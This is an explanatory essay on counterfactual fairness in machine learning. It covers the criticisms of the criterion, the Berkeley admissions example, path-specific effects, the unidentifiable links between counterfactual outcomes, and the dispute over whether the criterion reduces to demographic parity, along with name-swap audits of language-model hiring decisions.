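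They agree on the mathematics, but the gap is wider than Silva's example suggests. In the earlier example, an employer hires only women for one job and only men for the other. If the auditor's file does not record which job a person applied for, each person has a 50 percent chance of approval under either value of S, given the file. The probabilistic criterion therefore holds, although changing S would reverse every decision. The problem disappears if the auditor conditions on everything the employer uses, but an outside auditor may not be able to do that.

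Plečko and Bareinboim have a second objection, which applies even when every individual difference is zero. In their example, S is 0 for women and 1 for men at a startup, and

- performance is X = −S + U
- salary is S + X, plus some noise

In a hypothetical company, women perform one unit better on average, and a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel, so everyone earns what they would have earned as the other sex. These salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness, but women are underpaid for their work.

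Silva objects that the example contains no prediction, only an existing salary, and that he and his colleagues designed the criterion for building predictors. A fair prediction of salary would be U, which equals X + S, and S is no more suspicious in that formula than in the red car example. If performance should count even though sex affects it, he recommends a path-specific version of the criterion.

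This defends the criterion as a tool for designing predictors, but it leaves a problem for auditors, who examine existing rules. The salary rule X + S and the fair red car predictor X − 2S both add a term in S that cancels the effect of S on X. In the insurance case, the term removes a difference unrelated to driving, while at the startup it removes a difference in the quality of people's work. Both rules satisfy the criterion, so the reason for judging them differently has to come from a view about which effects of S are legitimate.

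### What happens when decisions must satisfy it

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) object to the results of imposing the criterion on decisions. In their main example, a college with a limited number of places sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and scores. Their definition of counterfactual fairness applies to average decisions. Among applicants with the same race and score, the share admitted must equal the share the college would admit if their race were different.

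In this example, they prove, the college has to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of score or race. The argument is short if the number of possible scores is finite:

1. Pick an applicant with the highest admission probability, say 70 percent, and suppose that this person belongs to group 1.
2. By the criterion, the average admission probability over all the scores that this person might have had in group 0 is also 70 percent.
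3. Nobody's probability exceeds 70 percent, so the average can only reach it if every one of those scores carries a 70 percent chance. If any score was possible, this covers everyone in group 0.
4. Any other member of group 1 would therefore have had a 70 percent chance in group 0, and by the criterion must have the same chance now.

If the file also contains age, and race does not affect age, the college may admit people by age but still not by score.

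Their second result concerns decision-makers who all want more graduates but place different weights on diversity. For almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy with the same number of places that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the counterfactually fair policy was the lottery, and an alternative produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from largely the same team, restates the conclusion with the word "typically".

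The lottery result does not apply to the running model. Being in group 1 adds exactly two points to a person's score, so their score in one group determines their score in the other, and step 3 does not cover everyone. A college could admit members of group 1 who score above 3 and members of group 0 who score above 1. This policy is counterfactually fair because it selects exactly the people with U above 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the exception but expect it to be rare, because race probably affects test scores differently for different people.

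Silva's paper does not discuss this result, but its distinction between predictions and decisions offers a possible reply. A college can predict each applicant's first-year average separately, but its offers depend on one another because places are limited. Silva would apply counterfactual fairness to the prediction and then let the college combine that prediction with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. He writes that anyone who expects the criterion to deliver Pareto optimality by itself has "seriously misunderstood it".

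This answers the complaint about dominated policies well, since the college can still pursue graduation and diversity at the decision stage. It answers the lottery result less well, because the averaging argument also applies to predictions. Suppose that luck on the day affects the test, so that the score is X = 2S + U + N, and that a person's luck N would have been an independent draw if S had been different. If N is standard normal, the best estimate of U from the file is (X − 2S)/2. For the applicant with S=1 and a score of 2.5, the estimate is 0.25. With S=0, this applicant's expected score would have been 0.25 and the expected estimate only 0.125, so a prediction based on the estimate is unfair. A prediction based on U itself would still be fair, but the college cannot recover U from the file. If the applicant's luck would have been the same with S=0, the score would have been 0.5, the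 estimate would have stayed at 0.25, and the prediction would have been fair.

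## What changing the protected attribute means, and which of its effects count

In the running model, do(S=0) overrides a coin flip, so it is clear what changes and what stays the same. For race or sex, the criterion also assumes that there is something definite to change and that any difference the change makes to a prediction is unfair. Philosophers and legal scholars dispute the first assumption, and Kusner and colleagues themselves relax the second in the supplement to their paper.

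### Is there something to change?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine a rejected Latina applicant, Nora, and ask what it means to say that she would have got in had she not been Latina. They think the answer depends on what race is, and they consider three views:

- Biological essentialists sort people into races by inherited physical features. Changing Nora's race would mean changing those features.
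- Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Social constructivists hold that history and power created races. On one influential version, ancestry and appearance mark a person's place in a social hierarchy.

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that constructivists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and that the concept arguably cannot be changed counterfactually apart from that purpose. That leaves essentialism, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They conclude that the counterfactual approach may require an incoherent theory of race.

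The step about constructivism is weak, because citizenship is also a product of history and law, yet it makes sense to ask how someone's life would have gone with a different citizenship. Kasirzadeh and Smart also take the criterion to hold everything about the person fixed except race, but that describes an attribute swap, not counterfactual fairness.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a more precise argument, which concerns sex:

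1. A causal graph with arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission treats each arrow as a separate mechanism. An analyst can alter one and leave the rest as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this modularity, and it is close to the assumption of autonomy behind the do-operator.
2. Modularity makes sense only if a cause and its effects are distinct things. A thrown rock and a broken window are distinct. August and summer are not: August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, but is by definition part of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such a relation constitutive.
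3. Many supposed effects of a social category are constitutive of it. Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope help to make Catholicism what it is. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, modularity would imply that "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects.
4. Sex as a social status likewise consists partly in patterns such as who studies mathematics. An intervention that removed those patterns would change what sex means, and with it how sex influences admissions.

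To support the last step, they compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but nobody would equate this with sex discrimination. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobe type would become a category worth protecting. So the reason for protecting sex is the same set of patterns that the graph shows as its effects. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes the corresponding view of race, that the category includes the non-racial attributes that tend to go with membership. Critics who hold this view deny that a comparison with those attributes held equal can measure an effect of race.

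Kusner and colleagues call it counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat do(S=s) as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. They add that unfairness is real only because plausible causal chains run from race to decisions. Silva uses a blunter term, "zombie", for the argument that race cannot be a cause in any meaningful sense because it has many components and no single intervention obviously controls them all.

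Silva is right that this conclusion does not follow. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim that some of the components are not effects at all, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing from practical difficulty.

Even if their argument is right, it threatens some counterfactuals more than others. They accept that one person's features can vary, since we can easily imagine a Catholic who skips Mass. Their objection applies when an analyst alters the category itself. Counterfactual fairness changes one applicant's group, along with all the features that S affects, and leaves society's categories as they are. In the running model, it makes no difference whether the two extra points are an effect of membership in group 1 or part of what constitutes that membership.

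The objection is stronger against calculations that change S but hold some of its supposed effects fixed. It also raises a question about the background variables, because the criterion requires them to describe something about the applicant that S does not affect. Anyone who thinks that sex shapes interests, confidence and upbringing will find little that qualifies.

### Changing a name

Experimenters can change how a decision-maker perceives a person's race, which is one component of race. Kusner and colleagues describe randomising the names on job applications as an intervention on "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race, but an experimenter can state which name went on which application without such agreement.

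Changing the name on a job application changes a signal to the employer but not the applicant's life history. This test resembles the attribute swap, except that it changes a name instead of the recorded value of S. It has the same limitation, because an employer who uses the raw score as its prediction would pass even if S affected the score.

Economists have run such experiments on employers for decades. The best-known one sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and applicants with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the method to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had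 the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and asked for a yes or no on a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

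The pairs also make it possible to count how many decisions changed, which field experiments on human employers usually cannot do. GPT-3.5-turbo's decision was yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gives the 2.12-point gap, and the total of 1,396 gives a switch rate of 5.8 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, the decision changed in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2 percent. These figures imply that the decision favoured the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the White name in about 1,460, so most of the switches cancelled out in the average.

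Some of the switches may have little to do with race. A model might react to a particular name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that names also suggest social class, which their name-based design cannot separate from race. They tested five newer models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. When a model ranked four candidates side by side, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

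The measured effect can depend on which signal is used. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and recorded how each signal shifted the answers compared with no signal. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the signal was the same, while the shifts for one racial group under two different types of signal correlated at only about 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users and others produced less favourable ones.

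These results support Kasirzadeh and Smart's demand that analysts specify what they are changing, but not their doubt that anything suitable can be changed. A name experiment measures the effect of names, and to describe that effect as the effect of perceived race, an auditor would need to show that other signals of race lead to the same result.

### The choice of department at Berkeley

Name experiments hold the rest of the file fixed, so they miss any disadvantage already in it. Whether that is a flaw depends on the second premise, that every effect of S is unfair. The standard case for debating that premise is graduate admissions at Berkeley.

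The university received applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women in the autumn of 1973. It admitted 44.2 percent of the men and 34.6 percent of the women, a gap of 9.6 points, compared with 14 in the simplified model from the first section. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues found no significant difference in admission rates within departments. A larger share of women than men had applied to departments that were hard to get into, and Bickel's team concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination.

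The counterfactual fairness criterion leads to the opposite conclusion in the simplified model, because a woman who applied to arts might have chosen science had she been a man. Kusner and colleagues do not accept this conclusion, because they judge the gap acceptable if the choice of department is under the applicant's control. They therefore need a way to count some effects of S and exempt others.

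A gap between groups can arise in three ways:

- A direct effect runs along the arrow from S to the decision, as when a committee prefers men.
- An indirect effect runs through a mediator, such as the choice of department.
- A spurious effect comes from a confounder of S and the decision. It contributes to the observed gap but is not an effect of S.

In the earlier example of a lender that looks only at region, the 24-point gap is spurious if region is a confounder and indirect if group affects where people live.

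To separate direct from indirect effects, suppose the Berkeley committees give men a 10-point bonus, so that Y = 1 if U_Y is below 0.1 + 0.7D + 0.1S. The admission rate for women stays at 45 percent, while the rate for men rises from 59 to 69 percent, so the gap is 24 points.

If women kept their own choice of department but the committees treated them as men, 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55 percent would get in. This 10-point increase is the natural direct effect. If women chose departments as men do but the committees still treated them as women, 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59 percent would get in. This 14-point increase is the natural indirect effect. The two add up to the total effect of 24 points here because the bonus is the same in both departments, which need not be true in general.

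Pearl illustrates the natural direct effect with an experiment in which female applicants keep their preferred department but change the sex on the application form. Changing the name on an application is the same kind of manipulation, so a name experiment estimates a direct effect, the effect of the signal with the rest of the file held fixed.

The controlled direct effect assigns everyone to one department and then compares do(S=1) with do(S=0). It is useful when departments discriminate in opposite directions. Women apply to science and arts in equal numbers, so if science gave men 10 extra points and arts gave women 10 extra points, the natural direct effect for women would be zero. The controlled direct effects would be 10 in science and −10 in arts.

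Path-specific counterfactual fairness applies these distinctions to individual files. The analyst first decides which paths from S to the prediction are unfair. In Kusner and colleagues' version, the features that lie on none of those paths keep their actual values, written x_F, and the criterion requires

P(Ŷ_{s, x_F} = y | X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ_{s′, x_F} = y | X=x, S=s)

for every file, every prediction y and every value s′. If only the direct path is unfair, the department stays as it is. The original Berkeley model then satisfies the criterion, since a woman who applied to arts has a 10 percent chance of admission under either sex. With the bonus, her chance would be 20 percent as a man, so the criterion fails.

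### Was there a direct effect in 1973?

Bickel and his colleagues compared admission rates within departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* examines what this comparison can establish under three definitions of fairness:

- Graphical: there is no arrow from sex to admission.
- Interventional: the controlled direct effect is zero in every department.
- Counterfactual: with the department held fixed, changing an applicant's sex would never change the decision.

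In the models the paper considers, the graphical and counterfactual definitions are equivalent, and both are stricter than the interventional one. A committee that tossed a coin and admitted women on heads and men on tails, like the employer in the earlier coin example, would satisfy only the interventional definition.

Despite this difference, if there is no hidden confounding, all three definitions lead to the same statistical test, which checks whether admission is independent of sex within each department. So does the path-specific criterion with department exempt. If the records fail the test, admissions were unfair under all of these definitions, but passing it doesn't rule out an effect of the coin-toss kind.

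Hidden confounding makes the test unreliable. Soon after the original analysis, the statistician William Kruskal objected that a factor such as state of residence might influence both the department a person chose and their chance of admission. Technical skill could do the same. Suppose women applied to engineering only if they were exceptionally skilled, while men applied regardless of skill. Equal admission rates would then mean that the department held women to a higher standard.

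Even with such a confounder, one consequence of fairness remains testable, provided that nothing confounds sex itself. If sex has no direct effect, each person would either get into a given department d or not, whatever their sex. The share of men who apply to d and get in cannot exceed the share of people whom d would admit. The share of women who apply to d and fail cannot exceed the share whom d would reject. Since those two limits add up to 1,

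P(D=d, Y=1 | S=1) + P(D=d, Y=0 | S=0) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* checks these inequalities on the records of the six largest departments. It draws a million samples from the admission patterns that are plausible given the data, and none violates them.

A violation would have shown a direct effect, but finding no violation doesn't rule out a direct effect, so the paper calls fairness in this case "undecidable". The test is also easy to pass, because the inequalities hold automatically for any department where the percentage of men who apply there and the percentage of women who do add up to no more than 100. When applicants are spread over six departments, even severe discrimination can go undetected.

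### One definition with two settings

Most of the criteria so far are special cases of a single definition by Wu and colleagues, which they call path-specific counterfactual fairness, or PC fairness. The analyst chooses a set of paths, π, along which the change in S travels, and a set of facts, O, about the people in question. The effect of changing S from s₀ to s₁ is the difference between two probabilities of a given decision, both conditional on O:

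- the probability when S is s₁ along the paths in π and s₀ along all the others
- the probability when S is s₀ along every path

A prediction satisfies PC fairness if the difference is zero. A looser version allows a difference of up to a tolerance τ.

For the Berkeley model with the 10-point bonus, the effects of changing S from female to male are, in percentage points:

| Facts known (O) | All paths | Direct path only | Path through department only |
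|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Woman, applied to arts | 38 | 10 | 28 |
| Woman, applied to science | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues' definition gives the interventional contrast when it uses no facts and counts all paths. It gives counterfactual fairness when the facts are all of the person's recorded attributes, S and X, and all paths count. It gives individual direct discrimination when the facts are the same but only the direct path counts. To measure indirect discrimination in a whole system, the analyst uses either no facts or only S, and counts the paths through "redlining" attributes, which are features whose use in the decision has no legal justification.

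The facts can also include the real outcome. With S and Y as the facts, the definition covers counterfactual error rates, which concern groups such as women who repaid their loans. Wu and colleagues also identify a combination that they believe nobody had studied, individual indirect discrimination. If department were a redlining attribute, the 28 points for women who applied to arts would be an example. (Where the data do not determine an effect, they calculate bounds instead.)

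Spurious effects do not appear in the scheme because π contains only causal paths that start at S.

### Choices that data cannot settle

An analyst needs data and causal assumptions to fill in the table, but choosing which column to use is a moral judgment. Kusner and colleagues exempt the choice of department because, they argue, "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" produced it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics as part of the problem. In their view, knowing how women would fare without that pattern does not settle whether a practice discriminates in the actual world. If choosing mathematics is part of what sex means socially, the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters much less morally.

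Both sides can agree on the admissions records. Further evidence could show, for example, that teachers had discouraged girls from studying science, but not how much discouragement it takes before a choice is no longer the applicant's own.

The law gives partial guidance on which effects count. Plečko and Bareinboim relate direct effects to disparate treatment, the legal doctrine that prohibits using the protected attribute in a decision. A second doctrine, disparate impact, covers apparently neutral practices that harm a protected group, but it can permit features relevant to the job. US employment law prohibits sex as "a motivating factor" even when other factors also motivated the decision, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider a direct effect of sex an incomplete or even inaccurate account of what the law forbids. People can also disagree with a society's legal decisions about which effects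 to permit.

The choice of protected attributes is also a value judgement, as Silva emphasises. So is the decision to ignore spurious effects, since a legislator might object to the lender's 24-point gap even if region is a confounder. Which facts go into O depends partly on what the auditor knows, but also on a view about whose treatment matters, because those facts determine which people's gains and losses can cancel out.

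## Why a structural causal model is needed, and the dispute over demographic parity

Suppose an auditor has made those value judgements, decided that every effect of S on a decision counts as unfair, and can run a perfect experiment. The experiment assigns S to people at random at birth and does not otherwise interfere with their schooling, test scores or careers. Comparing the two groups would give the approval rates under do(S=0) and do(S=1) without a causal graph or adjustment for confounders. It would not show whether the decisions are counterfactually fair, because each person is observed under only one value of S.

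### What two approval rates leave open

Let p₀ and p₁ be the approval rates under do(S=0) and do(S=1), and let a be the share of people who would be approved under both. Then a share p₁ − a would be approved only under do(S=1), and a share p₀ − a only under do(S=0). The switch rate is the sum of these two shares, p₀ + p₁ − 2a.

The experiment measures p₀ and p₁ but not a, because nobody receives both decisions. Arithmetic puts some limits on a. It cannot be larger than the smaller approval rate, and it cannot be negative. If the two rates add up to more than 1, the people approved under do(S=0) and the people approved under do(S=1) must also overlap by at least p₀ + p₁ − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of a into the formula gives

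|p₁ − p₀| ≤ switch rate ≤ min(p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁).

With approval rates of 0.5 and 0.6, a can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, so the switch rate can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The same experimental result fits an employer whose decision depends on S for one person in ten and an employer whose decision depends on S for nine people in ten. A larger experiment would measure the two approval rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. (Methods such as the one in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculate ranges of this kind for more complicated cases.)

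Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, make the same calculation for two equal rates. The range then starts at zero, so the decisions may be fair, but only at one of the infinitely many possible values of *a*. Fawkes and Evans also prove that no set of statistical independences, such as equal approval rates, limits the switch rate by itself. The level of the rates can limit it. For example, if an employer approves 5 percent of people under either value of S, at most 10 percent of decisions can switch.

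This does not mean that fair decisions are improbable. An employer who uses only features that S does not affect has a switch rate of zero. But we know this from how the employer decides and what S affects, not from the two approval rates.

Gao and colleagues could count switches in their study of names because a language model can read the same application twice, once with each name. But a different S might also have changed an applicant's schooling, which nobody can rerun. An auditor with access to the prediction rule can run it on any file, but needs to know what the applicant's file would have contained with a different S. A structural causal model supplies those contents by putting the same background variables into its equations under both values of S.

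### One dataset, many counterfactuals

The same problem arises for numerical predictions. In the running model, X = 2S + U, and a person has the same U whatever their S. In a more general model, each person has two background variables, U₀ and U₁, both standard normal and independent of S, with correlation ρ. A person with S = 0 has score X = U₀ and outcome Y = U₀, and a person with S = 1 has score X = 2 + U₁ and outcome Y = U₁. For example, U₀ could describe how well a person does at the schools open to group 0, and U₁ how well the same person does at the schools open to group 1. The running model is the special case ρ = 1.

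Each person's record depends on only one of the two variables, so the correlation ρ between them can't be determined from the data. For every ρ, scores average 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, with the same spread, and everyone's outcome equals X − 2S. A perfect experiment on S would give the same results.

In the original model, the prediction Ŷ = X − 2S was both accurate and counterfactually fair. It is still accurate, but changing a person's S now changes their prediction from U₀ to U₁ or the reverse. The difference U₁ − U₀ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 − 2ρ, so its average absolute value is 2√((1 − ρ)/π).

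| ρ | Average size of the change in Ŷ | Switch rate if approval requires Ŷ > 0 | Score with S=0 of the applicant with S=1 and X=2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1/3 | mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 1/2 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| −1 | 1.60 | 1 | −0.5 |

An average change of 0.80 is large for predictions with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off at 0, both approval rates are 0.5, but the switch rate rises from 0 to 1 as ρ falls from 1 to −1.

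Silva makes this point by comparing two equations, where A is the protected attribute. In X = A + ε, a person has the same error term, ε, under every value of A, which implies that everybody would keep exactly the same rank if their group changed. In X = A + ε_A, each value of A has its own error term. He writes that the difference is "undetectable by experiment" but matters for counterfactual fairness, and that even experts can overlook how much the simpler equation assumes.

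De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, illustrates the range of possibilities with an invented drug trial. Raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves health by about 1.9 units on average. Alice received a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5, which is 2.8 below the average for that dose. Three models agree with every result of the trial but disagree about how Alice would have fared on a dose of 6:

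- If patients keep their rank, she would have scored 6.9.
- If the ranks are reversed, so that the patients who do worst on one dose do best on the other, she would have scored 12.6.
- If the two outcomes are only partly correlated, her score would have had a distribution centred on about 8.0.

De Lara concludes that analysts choose the link between a person's actual and counterfactual outcomes rather than estimate it, and proposes a way to state this choice separately from the testable part of the model. Kusner and colleagues accept the same limitation and write that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, so analysts should treat them as provisional conjectures.

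The conjecture is still better supported in some cases than in others. If an examination board adds two points to the marks of everyone in group 1, the single error term describes a known procedure, and ρ = 1 is a safe assumption. If S affects scores through twelve years at different schools, it is hard to believe that every pupil would have kept the same rank.

Another option is to give up on counterfactuals. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid called them metaphysical and recommended that researchers study only the effects of interventions. For fairness, this would mean relying on the interventional contrast, which is a population average. However, De Lara notes that French law recognises fairness only at the level of the individual.

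The choice of ρ also determines which predictions can be fair. At ρ = −1, X − 2S is unfair, but its absolute value is fair because U₀ and U₁ differ only in sign. For any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, an applicant could have had any score in the other group, so a prediction computed from X and S without randomness is fair only if it is the same for everyone. Similarly, Fawkes and Evans prove that for discrete data, in almost all causal models, the only counterfactually fair functions of the data are those that use only features S does not affect.

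### The claim that the two criteria are equivalent

Demographic parity compares only observed groups, so an auditor can check it without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, use two theorems to argue that this simpler check is enough. If they are right, no one needs to consider ρ.

Theorem 5 in their paper derives demographic parity from counterfactual fairness. The proof first averages the criterion over all files, as in the earlier proof that a counterfactually fair prediction has an interventional contrast of zero. It then uses the assumption that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute, which makes the interventional distributions equal to the observed ones. The theorem is correct under that assumption.

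Theorem 4 goes in the other direction. It takes any prediction rule that satisfies demographic parity and turns it into a supposedly counterfactually fair one:

1. Let u be the output of the rule for a person's file, and call u an estimate of the person's latent variables.
2. Because the rule satisfies parity, u has the same distribution in every group, as an independent background variable should.
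3. Define a new predictor that simply returns u. The protected attribute does not appear in its formula, so changing the attribute while keeping u the same does not change the prediction.

Silva says the error is treating u as a background variable. He calls this reification, because Rosenblatt and Witter construct a quantity from the data and then treat it as a real latent cause. The rule computes u from the file, and S affects the file, so u may change when S changes. Step 2 shows only that each value of u is equally common in both groups. A background variable must also stay the same for each person when S changes, and parity gives no information about whether u does.

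The employer who hires only women for one job and only men for the other illustrates the problem. If half of each sex applies for each job, the rule satisfies demographic parity. Following the proof, let u be the hiring decision and let the new predictor return u. The new predictor makes the same decisions as the old one, and changing an applicant's sex would still reverse every decision.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate part of this objection. They note that Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that a predictor that satisfies demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair in a given causal model. They explain that their own theorem applies when they have only the predictor and can build a causal model of their choice.

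A weaker claim is true. For any rule that satisfies demographic parity, some causal model fits the observed data and makes the rule counterfactually fair. The model draws a prediction v for each person from the distribution that both groups share. It then draws the person's score under S=0 from the members of group 0 whose prediction is v, and their score under S=1 from the members of group 1 whose prediction is v. Each person therefore gets the same prediction under either value of S.

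However, Silva points out that an adversary can also choose a model that fits the data and makes the rule unfair. Drawing each person's two scores independently produces such a model, unless the rule gives everyone the same prediction. For the rule X − 2S in the running model, the construction that makes the rule fair gives ρ = 1, and independent draws give ρ = 0. A company that could choose its own causal model could therefore certify any rule that satisfies parity as counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness is a claim about the model that actually describes the applicants, and Theorem 4 does not address that claim.

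*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) relies partly on the supposed equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* to reject counterfactual fairness as a monitoring criterion, arguing that it must share the weaknesses of demographic parity.

### The law school experiments

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting the first-year grades of US law students from their race, gender, college grades and scores on the law school admission test. Three are their versions of methods by Kusner and colleagues, called Levels 1 to 3. Level 1 leaves out race and gender. Level 2 estimates a latent variable called "knowledge" and predicts from that alone. Level 3 predicts from residuals, the part of each student's marks that race and gender do not predict. Two simpler methods adjust grades so that the groups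 match. One standardises grades within each group, and the other gives each student the grade at the same rank in the whole population. The last method is an ordinary regression on all features.

A statistical test checked whether the predictions differed between the four combinations of race and gender. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that they did.

| Method | Prediction error | p-value of the parity test |
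|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.881 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Level 1 (without race and gender) | 0.933 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Level 2 (latent knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardising within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple methods beat all three levels on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The accuracy claim is not quite right, since Level 3 has a smaller error than either method. The simple methods do beat Level 2, the only level that passes the parity test. But this result has no bearing on whether parity implies counterfactual fairness, because nobody knows what grades these students would have had with a different race or gender.

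Silva objects that the experiment misrepresents Level 1. In the original paper, Level 1 allows only features that the protected attributes do not affect, whereas Rosenblatt and Witter used all features except race and gender, the "unawareness" approach that Kusner and colleagues argue against. He also rejects their description of Level 3 as an ostensibly counterfactually fair method that fails parity. Level 3 is fair only if its causal model is correct. That model assumes that the residuals are independent of race and gender, but the same test showed that they are not. The parity failure is therefore useful evidence against the causal model.

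Among 40 randomly chosen Black male students, the simple methods kept the order given by the ordinary regression, while Levels 1 to 3 changed it. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the order within each group must stay stable for predictions to be trustworthy. Silva replies that changes in order should be expected in these data because the available features predict grades poorly. Even an ordinary regression ranks students in a very different order from their actual grades.

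### When counterfactual fairness does imply parity

Theorem 5 depends on an assumption about how the groups came about, which is easiest to see by comparing two equations. For members of group 1, counterfactual fairness implies

P(Ŷ₁ = y | S=1) = P(Ŷ₀ = y | S=1).

Demographic parity requires

P(Ŷ₁ = y | S=1) = P(Ŷ₀ = y | S=0).

The left sides are the same, so a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies parity exactly when the right sides are also equal. This means that the members of group 1 would have received the same distribution of predictions as the actual group 0 if they had belonged to group 0. The usual justification is ignorability, the assumption that the features people would have under each value of S are independent of their actual S. Random assignment guarantees this. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues had already derived parity for cases like the red car, where the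 file determines the background variables and these are independent of S.

Where ignorability holds, a gap between the groups is enough to refute counterfactual fairness. For instance, if nothing confounds sex in the Berkeley records, the proof in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* implies that the overall gap in admission rates rules out counterfactual fairness, without any analysis by department.

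When there is confounding, counterfactual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity, as in the case of the lender who looks only at an applicant's region. Path-specific versions of the criterion do not guarantee parity either. In the simplified Berkeley model, admissions count as fair once the choice of department is exempted, but the gap in admission rates remains.

### People missing from the data

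Even when S is as good as random in the whole population, it may not be in a dataset that includes only some people. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines this problem. Ignorability among law school applicants would mean that the male applicants, had they been born female, would have looked like the actual female applicants. But some of them might then never have applied. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

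Suppose that, in the running model, only people who score above 1 apply for the job. Then 84 percent of group 1 apply but only 16 percent of group 0, whose members need a higher U to reach the same score. U is independent of S in the population, but among applicants it averages 0.29 in group 1 and 1.53 in group 0. The prediction Ŷ = U is still counterfactually fair, but it fails demographic parity among applicants because its group means differ by 1.24 points.

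An analyst who sees only the applicants and assumes ignorability will also misjudge the effect of S. Applicants' scores average 2.29 in group 1 and 1.53 in group 0, so the effect appears to be 0.76 points instead of 2. Subtracting 0.76 from every score in group 1 would give both groups the same average prediction. But each member of group 1 would still receive a prediction 1.24 points higher than they would have in group 0. The applicant with S=1 and a score of 2.5 would have scored 0.5 in group 0 and would not have applied.

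Fawkes and colleagues consider attributes such as birth sex, which they assume are as good as random in the whole population (ignorability). They prove that all counterfactually fair predictions satisfy demographic parity in the dataset if and only if ignorability still holds after selection into the dataset. They do not extend this result to race, because the race a child is born into correlates with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, which makes ignorability doubtful even before selection.

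They also derive a test of whether ignorability holds after selection. Suppose women overall are r times as likely as men to enter a dataset, with r below 1. If ignorability holds, no woman can have a probability above r of being included, whatever her features. In the Adult census data, r is about 0.475. But the dataset includes every census respondent who met certain fixed conditions, such as working a positive number of hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women who met the conditions had probability 1 of being included, so ignorability fails. A dataset that passes the test may still violate ignorability.

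Fawkes and colleagues consider two other meanings an analyst could give the fitted counterfactuals. The comparison could cover only people who would have applied under either sex, but nobody can tell who they are. Or it could represent a change of sex at the moment of application. The applicant's earlier grades would then stay the same, and the correct calculation would be the attribute swap.

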